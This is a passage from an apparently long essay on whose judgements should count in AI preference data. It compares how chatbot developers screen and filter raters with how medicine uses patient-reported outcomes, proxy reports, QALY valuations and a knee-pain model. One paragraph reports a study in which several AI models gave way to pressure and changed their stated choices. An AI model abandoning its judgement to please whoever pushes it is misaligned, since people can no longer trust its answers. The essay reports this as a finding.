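They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority verdict on each request. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the verdicts given by panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% may count both sets of flips, in which case dropping only the inconsistent raters would flip fewer verdicts.

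The more consistent half of raters also rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. A company that filters out inconsistent raters therefore also filters out lenient ones, and will probably end up with a stricter chatbot. The data don't show that the strict raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

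The researchers also couldn't predict who would be inconsistent. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained very little of the inconsistency. With 97 raters in this analysis, they could have missed small effects, and they didn't test illness or disability. But these results give a company no grounds for treating any group's answers as less stable than other people's.

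Some changes of mind are also informative. Suppose the patient picks A 90% of the time on bad days and 40% of the time on good days, and one day in three is bad. Overall she picks A about 57% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model of her choices would score A only about 0.27 points higher. She would look almost indifferent, even though she strongly prefers A on bad days.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that raters' stress may shift their choices in a similar way, and they regard such shifts as a distortion. That seems right for stress caused by the rating job itself. But a patient's pain is part of what qualifies them to say how to get through a day of back pain.

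### Wanting what one can get

Even a stable preference can be suspect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is why. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content. He was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how far it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting what they can't have, a society could do well by that standard while offering them very little.

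Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water but apparently didn't consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme gave them information. Nussbaum concludes that governments should make sure everyone can have certain basic things, such as bodily health, rather than rely on whether people say they are satisfied. People should then be free to decide what to do with those opportunities.

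A sceptic could use the same argument against the back-pain patient. Perhaps she likes A only because eleven years of failed treatment have taught her not to hope for anything better. If so, the more steadily she prefers A, the more thoroughly she seems to have adapted, and no answer she could give would count in her favour.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that people in bad conditions sometimes form preferences that are bad for them, and that outsiders may try to help change those conditions. But she denies that such preferences show that people can't think for themselves. Poor women often make reasonable trade-offs between bad options. For example, a woman who lets her husband eat first may know that she is hungry but want to keep the peace in a household she can't afford to leave. An outsider who sees only her choice may conclude that she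 doesn't value herself. Khader recommends asking such women about their reasons and involving them in deciding what would be better.

Elizabeth Barnes defends disabled people against a similar dismissal in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say that being disabled hasn't made their lives worse, and patients often rate their lives higher than outsiders do. Critics attribute this to adaptation. Barnes replies that they need an independent reason to think that disability makes life worse. Without one, they are assuming what they set out to prove, and could use the same argument to dismiss gay people who are glad to be gay. She connects this dismissal with Fricker's testimonial injustice.

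Barnes's reply does not refute Nussbaum's example. A doctor can establish that someone is malnourished without asking whether she is content. There is no comparable test for whether a disabled person's life is going well, and her own account is some of the best evidence. So the adaptive-preference argument works where there is separate evidence of harm, but that evidence then provides most of the reason to doubt the preference. If lying down slows recovery, that is a reason to doubt A, however the patient came to like it.

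It also isn't a reason to doubt that she wants A. The dispute is over whether A would be good for her. One way to find out whether she has merely adapted is to give her a real alternative, such as supervised exercise that she can skip on bad days, and see whether she still chooses A.

### What an unstable answer justifies

If the company asks the patient again next month and she picks B, her earlier answer was weak evidence of what she usually prefers. The company could ask her a third time, ask about bad days and good days separately, let her say she has no preference, or give that comparison less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, which they expect to add 5 to 10% to the cost.

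Keeping unstable answers has a downside too. Wu randomly flipped labels in training data to measure the damage to reward models. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. A company therefore has good reason to care about unstable answers, but not to discard everything the same rater says. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between people, so someone who scores a greeting at random may still have firm views about pain.

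A patient's unstable answer also isn't evidence for the specialist's answer. To justify substituting one for the other, the company would have to show that the specialist does better on the same question. The specialist might also choose differently next month, and Ghafouri and colleagues didn't compare raters with experts. Morris and colleagues did compare people with well-informed observers, and found that the observers knew less about what had driven the people's choices.

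Replacing the patient with an AI rater wouldn't avoid the problem either. Wu tested fifteen AI models, all older than today's best, by calmly telling each one that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine almost always rejected this false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead urged the models to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

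The person who answers more consistently doesn't necessarily know more. A patient may hesitate and contradict herself about what she can manage on a bad day, and still know more about it than a specialist who has never seen her on such a day.

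## What medicine learned by asking patients directly

For decades, medicine has turned statements like "I couldn't even have started on that" into evidence. Its main tool is the patient-reported outcome measure, a tested questionnaire that patients answer about their own health. The usual definition of a patient-reported outcome comes from 2009 guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides what companies may claim about their drugs. It is a report on a patient's health that comes straight from the patient, without interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. A nurse may read out the questions and write down the answers, but if she writes down what she thinks the patient meant, the result is no longer a patient-reported outcome.

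The definition covers who answers the questionnaire, but not how good the questionnaire is. A company that wants to advertise a drug as relieving pain also has to show where its questions came from and that the answers measure pain.

### Building a questionnaire

Questionnaire developers start by interviewing patients about what the condition is like, and continue until the interviews turn up nothing new. They use these interviews to write items, which are single questions with a fixed set of answers. They choose a period to ask about, often the past day or week, because people are poor at averaging over months. Then they watch other patients fill in a draft while thinking aloud, to check whether they understand the items as intended.

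One badly chosen word can invalidate a questionnaire item. *‘The body says it’* (Malpass, Mcguire and Macnaughton, 2021) describes a Spanish translation of a postnatal depression questionnaire that used *desgraciada* to describe sadness. In some regions of Mexico the word is an insult that can mean the child of a prostitute. Women there answered that they didn't have the symptom, although they did feel sad.

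To check reliability, developers give the questionnaire twice, perhaps two weeks apart, to people whose condition hasn't changed. Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between people's scores are all noise, to 1, where they are all real. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 for comparing groups and about 0.9 for decisions about one person. The condition has to be stable because the back-pain patient's answers differ between good days and bad ones.

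Validity, or whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to, is harder to check because nobody has a gold-standard label for pain, so developers test predictions instead. People waiting for a hip replacement should report more pain than people who had one a year ago, and scores should correlate more closely with scores on other pain questionnaires than with scores for hearing. If enough of these predictions hold, clinicians accept the questionnaire and then generally take each patient's answers as given. Developers therefore test the questions on many people, while a company that grades raters against gold-standard labels tests each person against an expert's answer.

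Developers also need to know the smallest change that matters. A common method is to ask patients whether they feel better than before, then take the average change in score among those who say "a little better". But one person's score may have to move a good deal further before anyone can be sure that it has moved at all. If $s$ is the standard deviation of scores (a measure of how widely they vary between people) and $R$ is the reliability, the smallest change that stands out from noise with 95% confidence is

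$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times s\sqrt{1-R}$$

Many health questionnaires use a scale on which $s$ is 10. With a reliability of 0.9, the formula gives about 8.8 points, yet researchers often regard a difference of 3 to 5 points as important. A trial can detect a difference that small because the noise averages out over hundreds of people, but a change that matters to one patient can be too small to distinguish from the noise in her answers.

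*Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening* looked for thresholds that would work for individual patients, using PRO-CTCAE, a questionnaire on the side effects of cancer treatment. For pain, it has separate questions on how often it occurs, how severe it is and how much it interferes with daily life.

### Wording that patients didn't choose

Statistical tests can fail to show that people understand a question differently from whoever wrote it. Malpass and colleagues found an example in the Multidimensional Dyspnoea Profile, a research questionnaire on breathlessness (dyspnoea is the clinical term). Older questionnaires mostly treated breathlessness as one thing, while this one asks separately about its unpleasantness, five physical sensations and five emotions. Its developers used statistics and laboratory work with patients and healthy people to narrow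 a list of 19 descriptions to the five sensations. They adapted the questions about emotions from research on pain.

Malpass visited 16 people with lung conditions, aged 69 to 90, and asked them to think aloud as they filled in the questionnaire. One item is "I am breathing a lot". The developers meant it to capture increased ventilation, but several people thought it meant the opposite of being breathless, or described a healthy person exercising. One answered that it didn't apply, because "I'm trying to get what breath there is". Someone gasping for air could therefore tick the same box as someone breathing normally. Another person added "with difficulty" in brackets. Earlier researchers had found that a similar phrase confused patients, and one team had changed it to "breathing harder than usual".

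The participants were a small group of white people from support groups in one part of England, and Malpass and colleagues report only the items that caused the most trouble. Another comparison of breathlessness questionnaires concluded that patients readily understood this one. Still, an item is bad if some breathless people read it as "not breathless", and asking patients to think aloud revealed this problem when earlier validation studies in other countries had not.

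Malpass and colleagues call the mismatch a kind of testimonial injustice. It seems closer to Fricker's hermeneutical injustice, since the problem was that the available answers didn't fit, not that anyone disbelieved these people. The developers had consulted patients in a sense, because the earlier studies behind the items asked both patients and experts to judge them. But most of those studies had people choose from descriptions rather than supply their own. AI developers could test their rating forms with the same think-aloud method, by asking a dozen raters to say what they take "helpful" to mean as they fill in the form.

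### Side effects that doctors don't record

Cancer trials have traditionally relied on doctors to record side effects, including ones that only the patient can feel. Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment*, compared doctors' records with patients' own reports in three randomized trials, one of early breast cancer and two of advanced lung cancer. At the end of each treatment cycle, doctors graded the worst level of each side effect on a form that listed it by name. Patients filled in a questionnaire, choosing from "not at all", "a little", "quite a bit" and "very much". The comparison covered 1,090 patients for up to three cycles.

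| Side effect | Patients who reported it | Patients for whom doctors recorded it | Missed by doctors, of patients who reported it | Missed by doctors, of patients who answered "very much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of appetite | 62.3% | 18.5% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Nausea | 60.0% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| Vomiting | 26.0% | 23.5% | 47.3% | 13.0% |
| Constipation | 51.0% | 18.6% | 69.3% | 44.2% |
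| Diarrhoea | 35.7% | 22.8% | 50.8% | 24.1% |
| Hair loss | 50.8% | 19.1% | 65.2% | 42.7% |

For loss of appetite, doctor and patient agreed in 51.1% of cases. Given how often each of them reported it, chance alone would have produced 42.3%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two parties, is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.511 - 0.423}{1 - 0.423} \approx 0.15$$

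The other five side effects had kappas between 0.24 and 0.45.

Some doctors may have left out loss of appetite because the cancer itself can cause it, so they didn't consider it a side effect. That explanation doesn't work well for hair loss, which the treatment usually causes and which is often visible. Mildness alone doesn't explain the omissions either, because the grading system told doctors to record mild symptoms, and Di Maio and colleagues counted a side effect as recorded whatever grade the doctor gave it. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance. The two forms also covered different periods, the past week for patients and the whole cycle of three or four weeks for doctors, but if anything the longer period should have led doctors to record more.

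Some of the doctors probably never asked their patients, or asked and didn't write down the answer, so they didn't necessarily disbelieve them. Di Maio and colleagues mention an earlier study in which clinicians knew that researchers would compare their reports with the patients', and the two sets of reports agreed quite well on likely side effects. So clinicians can apparently do much better when they pay attention to the question.

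More recent comparisons mostly look similar. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer* (2026) covers 1,566 patients and reports low agreement for all six symptoms, with kappas from 0.07 to 0.34. The trial behind it began in 2007, so it is limited evidence about doctors today. In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* (2026), the share of reports that doctors missed ranged from 13% for vomiting to 70% for joint pain.

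*Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses* (2025) found that patients and doctors in routine care almost never agreed that a side effect was severe. Both recorded a severe effect in just one of 2,076 assessments, while in 27 only one of them did. Those 27 disagreements are only 1.3% of all assessments, but this low rate is not reassuring, because severe side effects were rarely recorded at all.

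When patients and doctors disagree, one way to find out who is right is to see whose reports predict what happens next. In *Disagreement between patient‐ and physician‐reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events* (2020), a study of 137 people with advanced bowel cancer, doctors recorded almost no symptoms before treatment, while 40% of patients had at least one that they rated "quite a bit" or "very much". Patients whose reports differed from their doctors' had a worse prognosis. Malpass and colleagues cite research by Nishimura and others in which people's own ratings of breathlessness predicted death better than measurements of their lungs did. The patients' reports evidently contained information about their bodies that the clinical record lacked.

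### Acting on the reports

If doctors miss symptoms, sending patients' reports straight to the clinic should help. Ethan Basch, an American oncologist, tested this with 766 people starting chemotherapy for advanced cancer at one New York hospital. One group rated 12 common symptoms online, both at and between appointments, and a severe or worsening symptom triggered an email to a nurse. The other group had usual care, discussing symptoms at appointments and phoning if worried. According to *Remote Oncology Care*, quality of life improved for 34% of the monitored patients and 18% of the others. Emergency department visits were also less common among the monitored patients, 34% of whom went at least once, compared with 41% of the others.

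The survival results attracted the most attention. Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017), in *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, reported a median survival of 31.2 months with monitoring and 26.0 without. Monitored patients died at a rate about 17% lower (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), though the interval only just excluded no effect. A plausible explanation is that nurses acted on 77% of alerts and monitored patients stayed on chemotherapy longer, for an average of 8.2 months against 6.3. But the trial took place at a single specialist hospital, and the researchers hadn't planned the survival analysis when they designed it.

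For a while, evidence seemed to be growing that symptom monitoring helps cancer patients live longer. Five of the six publications on survival in a 2021 review, *Additional Value of Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring in Cancer Care*, favoured monitoring. But *The Effects of Patient-Reported Outcome Screening on the Survival of People with Cancer* (2022) described the evidence as insufficient, with results from a larger trial, PRO-TECT, still to come.

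The PRO-TECT trial showed no survival benefit from symptom monitoring. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results for 1,191 people with advanced cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 52 cancer practices to weekly symptom surveys with alerts or to usual care. The hazard ratio for death was 0.99 (interval 0.83 to 1.17). Median survival was 42.0 months with monitoring and 43.5 without, according to The Hospitalist's report on Basch's 2023 conference presentation. Basch suggested there that the pandemic might have blunted the effect by disrupting care. That is possible, and the lower end of the interval equals the earlier trial's hazard ratio of 0.83. But PRO-TECT deserves more weight because it was larger, had survival as its main outcome and took place in ordinary practices.

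Other benefits did recur in PRO-TECT. Monitored patients averaged 1.02 emergency visits in a year, compared with 1.30 in the control group. Their physical function deteriorated after a median of 12.6 months, compared with 8.5, and their quality of life after 15.6 months, compared with 12.2. They also completed 91.5% of the weekly surveys, so sick people will keep answering questions, at least when someone reads the answers.

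Two German trials from 2026 help show where the benefit comes from. *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Karsten, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly monitoring and alerts with usual care in 909 women. After six months, the monitored women scored 5.4 points lower for fatigue, more than the 3.3 points the researchers considered important. Quality of life differed by 0.8 points, less than the 2.9 that would matter. Fewer monitored women died (hazard ratio 0.72), but this result was exploratory, and the researchers lost track of 26.7% of the control group and 14.3% of the monitored women.

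The women also knew, or could have guessed, which kind of care they were getting, and they rated their own fatigue. Those in the monitored group already reported less fatigue in their first questionnaire, completed after random assignment but before monitoring could have had any effect. This could be chance, or people may describe their symptoms differently when they expect help. Emergency visits are less open to this problem, so the PRO-TECT result on those visits is more convincing than the gains in reported symptoms.

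Deutsch, Volmer and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration*, set a harder test. All their patients, who had early breast cancer, got an app with advice and filled in six scheduled questionnaires. Only half also had a weekly check that could alert the clinic. Among the 487 patients in the analysis, the alerts reduced fatigue by 3.9 points, less than the 5 points that Deutsch and colleagues took as important, and the other differences were smaller still. So some of the gain in earlier trials may have come from extra information and contact. (The 3.9 points would have passed the threshold of 3.3 in the other German trial. The questionnaires differ, so the thresholds aren't interchangeable, but the choice of threshold clearly affects which benefits sound worthwhile.)

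Acting on what patients report also takes work. About a quarter of nurses in PRO-TECT were reluctant to keep using the system, partly because alerts meant more phone calls. Karsten and colleagues found that 48.5% of the contacts that followed an alert needed no further action. Catching symptoms early means accepting some false alarms, and a clinic that lacks the capacity to answer them will get little from the questionnaire.

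### When a patient's scale moves

Suppose the back-pain patient rates her pain 6 out of 10 in January. She then takes a course of supervised exercise, and in June she rates it 6 again. When her doctor asks her to rate her January pain again, she gives it an 8. Her original ratings show no change, but by her present standards she has improved by two points.

Researchers call this response shift. In an influential 1999 account, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three ways it can happen. People can recalibrate their scale, as she did, perhaps after a much worse episode. They can change their priorities, so that being able to work matters less and seeing friends matters more. Or they can come to understand the question differently, so that "good health" means being able to manage rather than having a body without pain.

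Asking people to rate the past again can detect recalibration, but it relies on memory. Someone who has spent five months exercising may want to believe it worked, and may remember January as worse than it was. So the doctor can't simply replace the old 6 with the new 8. Response shift is a change in what a rating means, which is different from an adaptive preference, where a person has stopped wanting something better.

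AI developers who collect scores from the same raters over many months could have the same problem. A rater who has seen thousands of chatbot answers may give a 6 to an answer she would once have given an 8. Recalibration is less of a problem when she chooses between two answers, because she judges them together, though her priorities can still change.

### Answering for someone else

Babies, people in a coma and some people with advanced dementia can't fill in a questionnaire. A relative, carer or clinician can answer for them, which is called a proxy report. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration discourages proxy reports of symptoms that only the patient can feel. For these patients, it recommends asking others only about what they can observe, such as crying or refusing food, and not about how much pain the patient feels.

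Research on proxies supports that caution. In a 2002 review, Sneeuw, Sprangers and Aaronson found that proxies and patients with chronic diseases agreed moderately well overall, and better about physical abilities that others can see than about feelings. Proxies also tended to report more problems than the patients did. Proxies can still be useful. A daughter who sees her father every day may notice a decline that he plays down, and when a patient can't communicate, a proxy's report may be the only one available. But a patient who can't answer one questionnaire may be able to answer another. Many people with mild or moderate dementia can still describe their own quality of life, especially if an interviewer helps them with the form.

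Proxies also need to know which question they are answering. Pickard and Knight pointed out in 2005 that one can ask a proxy how she rates the patient's health, or how she thinks the patient would rate it. A wife might think her husband's life is miserable but know that he would call it good. The specialist who picks answer B for the back-pain patient is in effect a proxy, and if the only question on his rating form is "which is better?", he can't tell whether to give his own opinion or predict hers.

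### Patients describe, the public sets the value

Health services have to compare treatments for very different conditions, such as a painkiller and a cancer drug, so they need a single scale for different kinds of suffering. Many use the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire in which patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels of severity for each, and a newer one has five. In many countries, members of the general public, rather than the patients, then decide how much each combination of answers is worth, on a scale where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative values are worse than being dead.

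A common way to find these values is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living ten years in a state of health and then dying, and asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is seven, the state is worth $7/10 = 0.7$. Multiplying the value of a state by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which many health services compare with a treatment's cost.

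The weights can make a large difference. Suppose the back-pain patient has some problems walking and doing her usual activities, moderate pain, and no trouble with washing, dressing or anxiety. Under the UK values that Paul Dolan published in 1997, from interviews with about 3,000 members of the public, her state is worth 0.69. If she ticks "extreme" instead of "moderate" pain, it falls to 0.16. She chooses which box to tick, but other people's answers set the size of the drop, which is more than half the value of full health.

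Other people may be wrong about what life is like for someone who is ill or disabled. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious or moderate disabilities, 54% rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Most outsiders would expect much less, and Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 similar healthy people, and prompted them to record their mood at random moments for a week. The two groups reported much the same mood, so the paradox isn't only a matter of how people use rating scales after the event. Healthy people who tried to imagine life on dialysis expected to feel much worse.

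One explanation is that people imagining an illness think about losing their health, while people who have lived with it for years have learned to manage and spend most of the day thinking about other things. That is a reason to trust patients' values over the public's, since patients know what the illness is like and the public has to imagine it. But in 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues studied people who had had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Former patients whose colostomy had been reversed valued life with one lower than current patients did, although both groups had experienced it. So experience doesn't settle whose values to use if people's judgements change again once they recover.

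The main argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for the health service and anyone might need it. People are choosing a kind of insurance, and most don't know which illnesses they will get. Patients also have a stake in the result, and different groups of patients might use the scale differently, which would make comparisons between conditions less fair.

Using patients' values doesn't always help patients, either. If the public values a year with some condition at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.8, a treatment that cures it for ten years is worth $10 \times (1 - 0.5) = 5$ QALYs by the public's values, but only 2 by the patients'. A treatment that extends a patient's life by ten years without curing the condition is worth 5 QALYs by the public's values and 8 by the patients'. Using patients' values therefore gives more weight to extending disabled people's lives and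 less to curing them.

The choice of whom to ask can become a question of discrimination. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatment for people on low incomes, partly because the ranking drew on a survey in which people without disabilities might have undervalued disabled lives. Sweden's drug reimbursement agency prefers values from people who live with the condition. No technical fact seems to decide between asking patients and asking the public, because the first concerns what a life is like and the second concerns who should share out common resources. It would make sense to use patients' values to describe life with a condition and to give the public a say in sharing out resources, but a single number can't easily reflect both.

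The EQ-5D does have one advantage over a reward model, because anyone can look up what it deducts for extreme pain and argue about it. Developers who combine manageability and long-term benefit in a chatbot's score also decide how much each counts, but patients usually can't see those weights.

### A model that learned from patients' pain

Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from X-rays with a system that Kellgren and Lawrence published in 1957. Grades run from 0 to 4 and depend mainly on bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from a problem in the knee that the grade doesn't capture.

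Kellgren and Lawrence developed their grades in white British populations, so the second explanation is worth taking seriously. Malpass and colleagues describe a similar problem among British miners between 1936 and 1945. The Medical Research Council took its standard for normal lung function from other miners, so a man who felt short of breath could be told that his lungs were healthy because they were typical for a miner.

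Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They used data from a large American arthritis study in which patients had X-rays and rated their own knee pain. Most medical AI systems of this kind learn to reproduce a radiologist's grade. Pierson and colleagues instead trained theirs to predict the patient's pain score from the X-ray, using 25,049 images from 2,877 people, and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 other people.

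Researchers measure how much of the racial gap in pain is explained by severity by comparing the average gap between Black and other patients with the gap among patients with the same severity. If a gap of 10 points shrinks to 9, severity explains 10% of it. Radiologists' grades explained 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval, 3% to 16%). The model's predictions explained 43%, or 4.7 times as much (interval, 3.2 to 11.8 times). Pierson and colleagues found similar results for patients with lower incomes and less education.

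Much of the extra pain probably has a physical source in the knee that is visible on an X-ray but that the standard grade misses. If so, doctors who relied on the grade had a seemingly good reason to discount accurate pain reports. This could affect treatment, because severity influences who gets a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues estimated that using the model's scores instead of the grades would roughly double the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery.

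But an image-reading model can also succeed for the wrong reasons. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained models on knee X-rays from the same arthritis study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models did better than chance, although a knee X-ray can't plausibly show what someone eats or drinks. They had apparently picked up on other information in the images, such as where the X-ray was taken. A model that could detect race in this way might shrink the racial gap by predicting more pain for Black patients, without finding anything wrong in their knees.

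Pierson and colleagues also found that the model's success depended on training it on a diverse group of patients. That fits their explanation, since a model can't learn about a kind of damage that rarely appears in its training data. But it also fits the shortcut, because a model needs diverse data to learn a link between race and pain. Scores that separate painful knees from less painful ones among Black patients alone would be better evidence, and identifying the damage itself would be the best.

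In preference-learning terms, Pierson and colleagues gave all the credibility weight to patients' reports and none to radiologists' grades. They didn't have to assume that every patient was accurate, because a single exaggerated or careless score has little effect on a model trained on thousands, as long as the errors don't all go in the same direction. Pain that leaves no trace in the X-ray also can't systematically affect the model's predictions.

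For that reason, the 57% of the gap that the model left unexplained isn't evidence of exaggeration. The pain might come from soft tissue that X-rays show poorly, from outside the knee, or from damage that the model failed to detect. A clinic could still misuse the score, as clinics can misuse opioid risk scores, by doubting any patient who reports more pain than the model predicts, even though the model was built from patients' testimony.

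## Who is asked, and who is screened out

Pierson and colleagues could train a model on patients' pain scores only because an arthritis study had asked patients for them. A company that trains a chatbot also has to choose whom to ask. It might never recruit the back-pain patient, or reject her after a trial task. Either way, her credibility weight is zero, while everyone the company hires starts with a weight of one.

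Giving the patient's rating zero weight is worse than giving it a small weight, because without that rating nothing in the data limits how far answer B's score can rise above answer A's. Collecting the rating and giving it a small weight also lets a company raise the weight later if it changes its mind.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers screened applicants. Applicants flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or political passages, and ranked answers by quality. They also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored out of 7. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and a score of 6 for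 the written replies. They couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

Agreeing with the researchers 75% of the time is quite a demanding standard. In earlier work on summarizing text, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a similar test. Screening also didn't produce a more uniform group. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for people OpenAI hired without testing. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3. That is reassuring about the model's general quality, but people can agree that one model is much better and still disagree about contentious answers.

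Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About a fifth were Filipino, another fifth were Bangladeshi, and 17% were American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. The published results don't cover health or disability. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rate each comparison. The researchers acknowledged that their raters weren't representative, and suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight.

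Anthropic chose raters differently in the same year, and Coyne classifies its process as evidence and OpenAI's as extension. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic invited American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It then kept those with the most sophisticated and varied chatbot conversations among the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also judge answers well. They banned a few workers for very poor data but didn't filter anyone for disagreeing. They later found that raters and researchers had agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

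Anthropic's method still gave some people much more influence than others. If 20 people supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, and everyone else together supplies the remaining 20%. Choosing people by their writing also favours fluent writers, which can exclude a patient who knows a great deal about back pain but doesn't write about it in an interesting way.

Screening raters by agreement seems to have become normal. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with one another and agreement with experts as two standard criteria for raters, and describes using the second to keep only those who agree closely with experts.

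### From crowdworkers to paid specialists

Raters who are hired still have little say over the questions. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, point out that most data labelers work in poorer countries and apply categories that clients in richer ones have chosen. The labelers seldom get a chance to challenge these categories.

Developers now also pay large numbers of professionals. Mercor, which sells training data, says about 30,000 of them use its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers. The article follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who had lost her work to AI. An AI interviewer asked her about her CV, and she then had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions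 that users might ask, ideal answers to them, and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal, but nobody told her whose model she was training.

Other coverage describes a similar workforce. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. In bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the trainers include underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and professionals facing layoffs.

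科技迷M explains that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had learned to sound clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write down what counts as good work.

A specialist who writes a grading checklist has more influence than one who rates a single answer. A pain specialist can award points for recommending exercise, and an AI rater can then apply that checklist to any number of answers. A patient with eleven years of back pain isn't asked, so no one has to overrule her. Requiring a medical qualification is sensible for judging claims about medication, but her experience doesn't appear on a CV, and a company that recruits by profession will find people like her only by accident.

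### What filters remove

Companies have good reason to check their raters' work, because people paid by the task earn more if they hurry, and some click without reading. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a filter that sees only people's answers can identify these spammers without removing honest people who disagree with the majority.

Only two of the 22 datasets considered were usable, mainly because the others lacked answers from known spammers. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and 19 of them (15%) were spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their working experiences on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them (19%) were spammers. Earlier researchers had identified the spammers using several kinds of evidence, including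 attention tests, but may have mislabeled some people.

Fleisig and colleagues scored each rater with three common methods and removed those with the lowest scores:

- With Cohen's kappa, they averaged each rater's agreement with every other rater.
- CrowdTruth multiplies a rater's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the group's combined answer. Disagreement costs less on items that divide the whole group.
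- MACE assumes that every item has one true answer, and that a rater either gives it or falls back on a habitual response. It estimates how often each rater gives the true answer. (MACE can also be used to give raters graded weights instead of removing them.)

A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey workers correctly, because that many were honest. On DICES, kappa and MACE beat 85% only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at about 2 to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as it removed more raters. On the survey, none of the three methods did better than removing nobody.

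The researchers also compared the average answer to each item after filtering with the average among honest raters. Every method eventually made the filtered average less accurate, and they conclude that removing fewer than 5% of raters is best. On DICES that means at most six people, less than a third of the spammers. Only a few spammers stand out. Once they are gone, many of the raters with the lowest scores are honest people with unusual opinions, and removing them pulls the average away from what honest people think. So a company that correctly estimated that 15% of its raters were spammers would probably get worse data by dropping the 15% with the lowest scores than by dropping only a few.

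The filters also look for the wrong kind of behaviour. Fleisig and colleagues measured how varied each person's answers were, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

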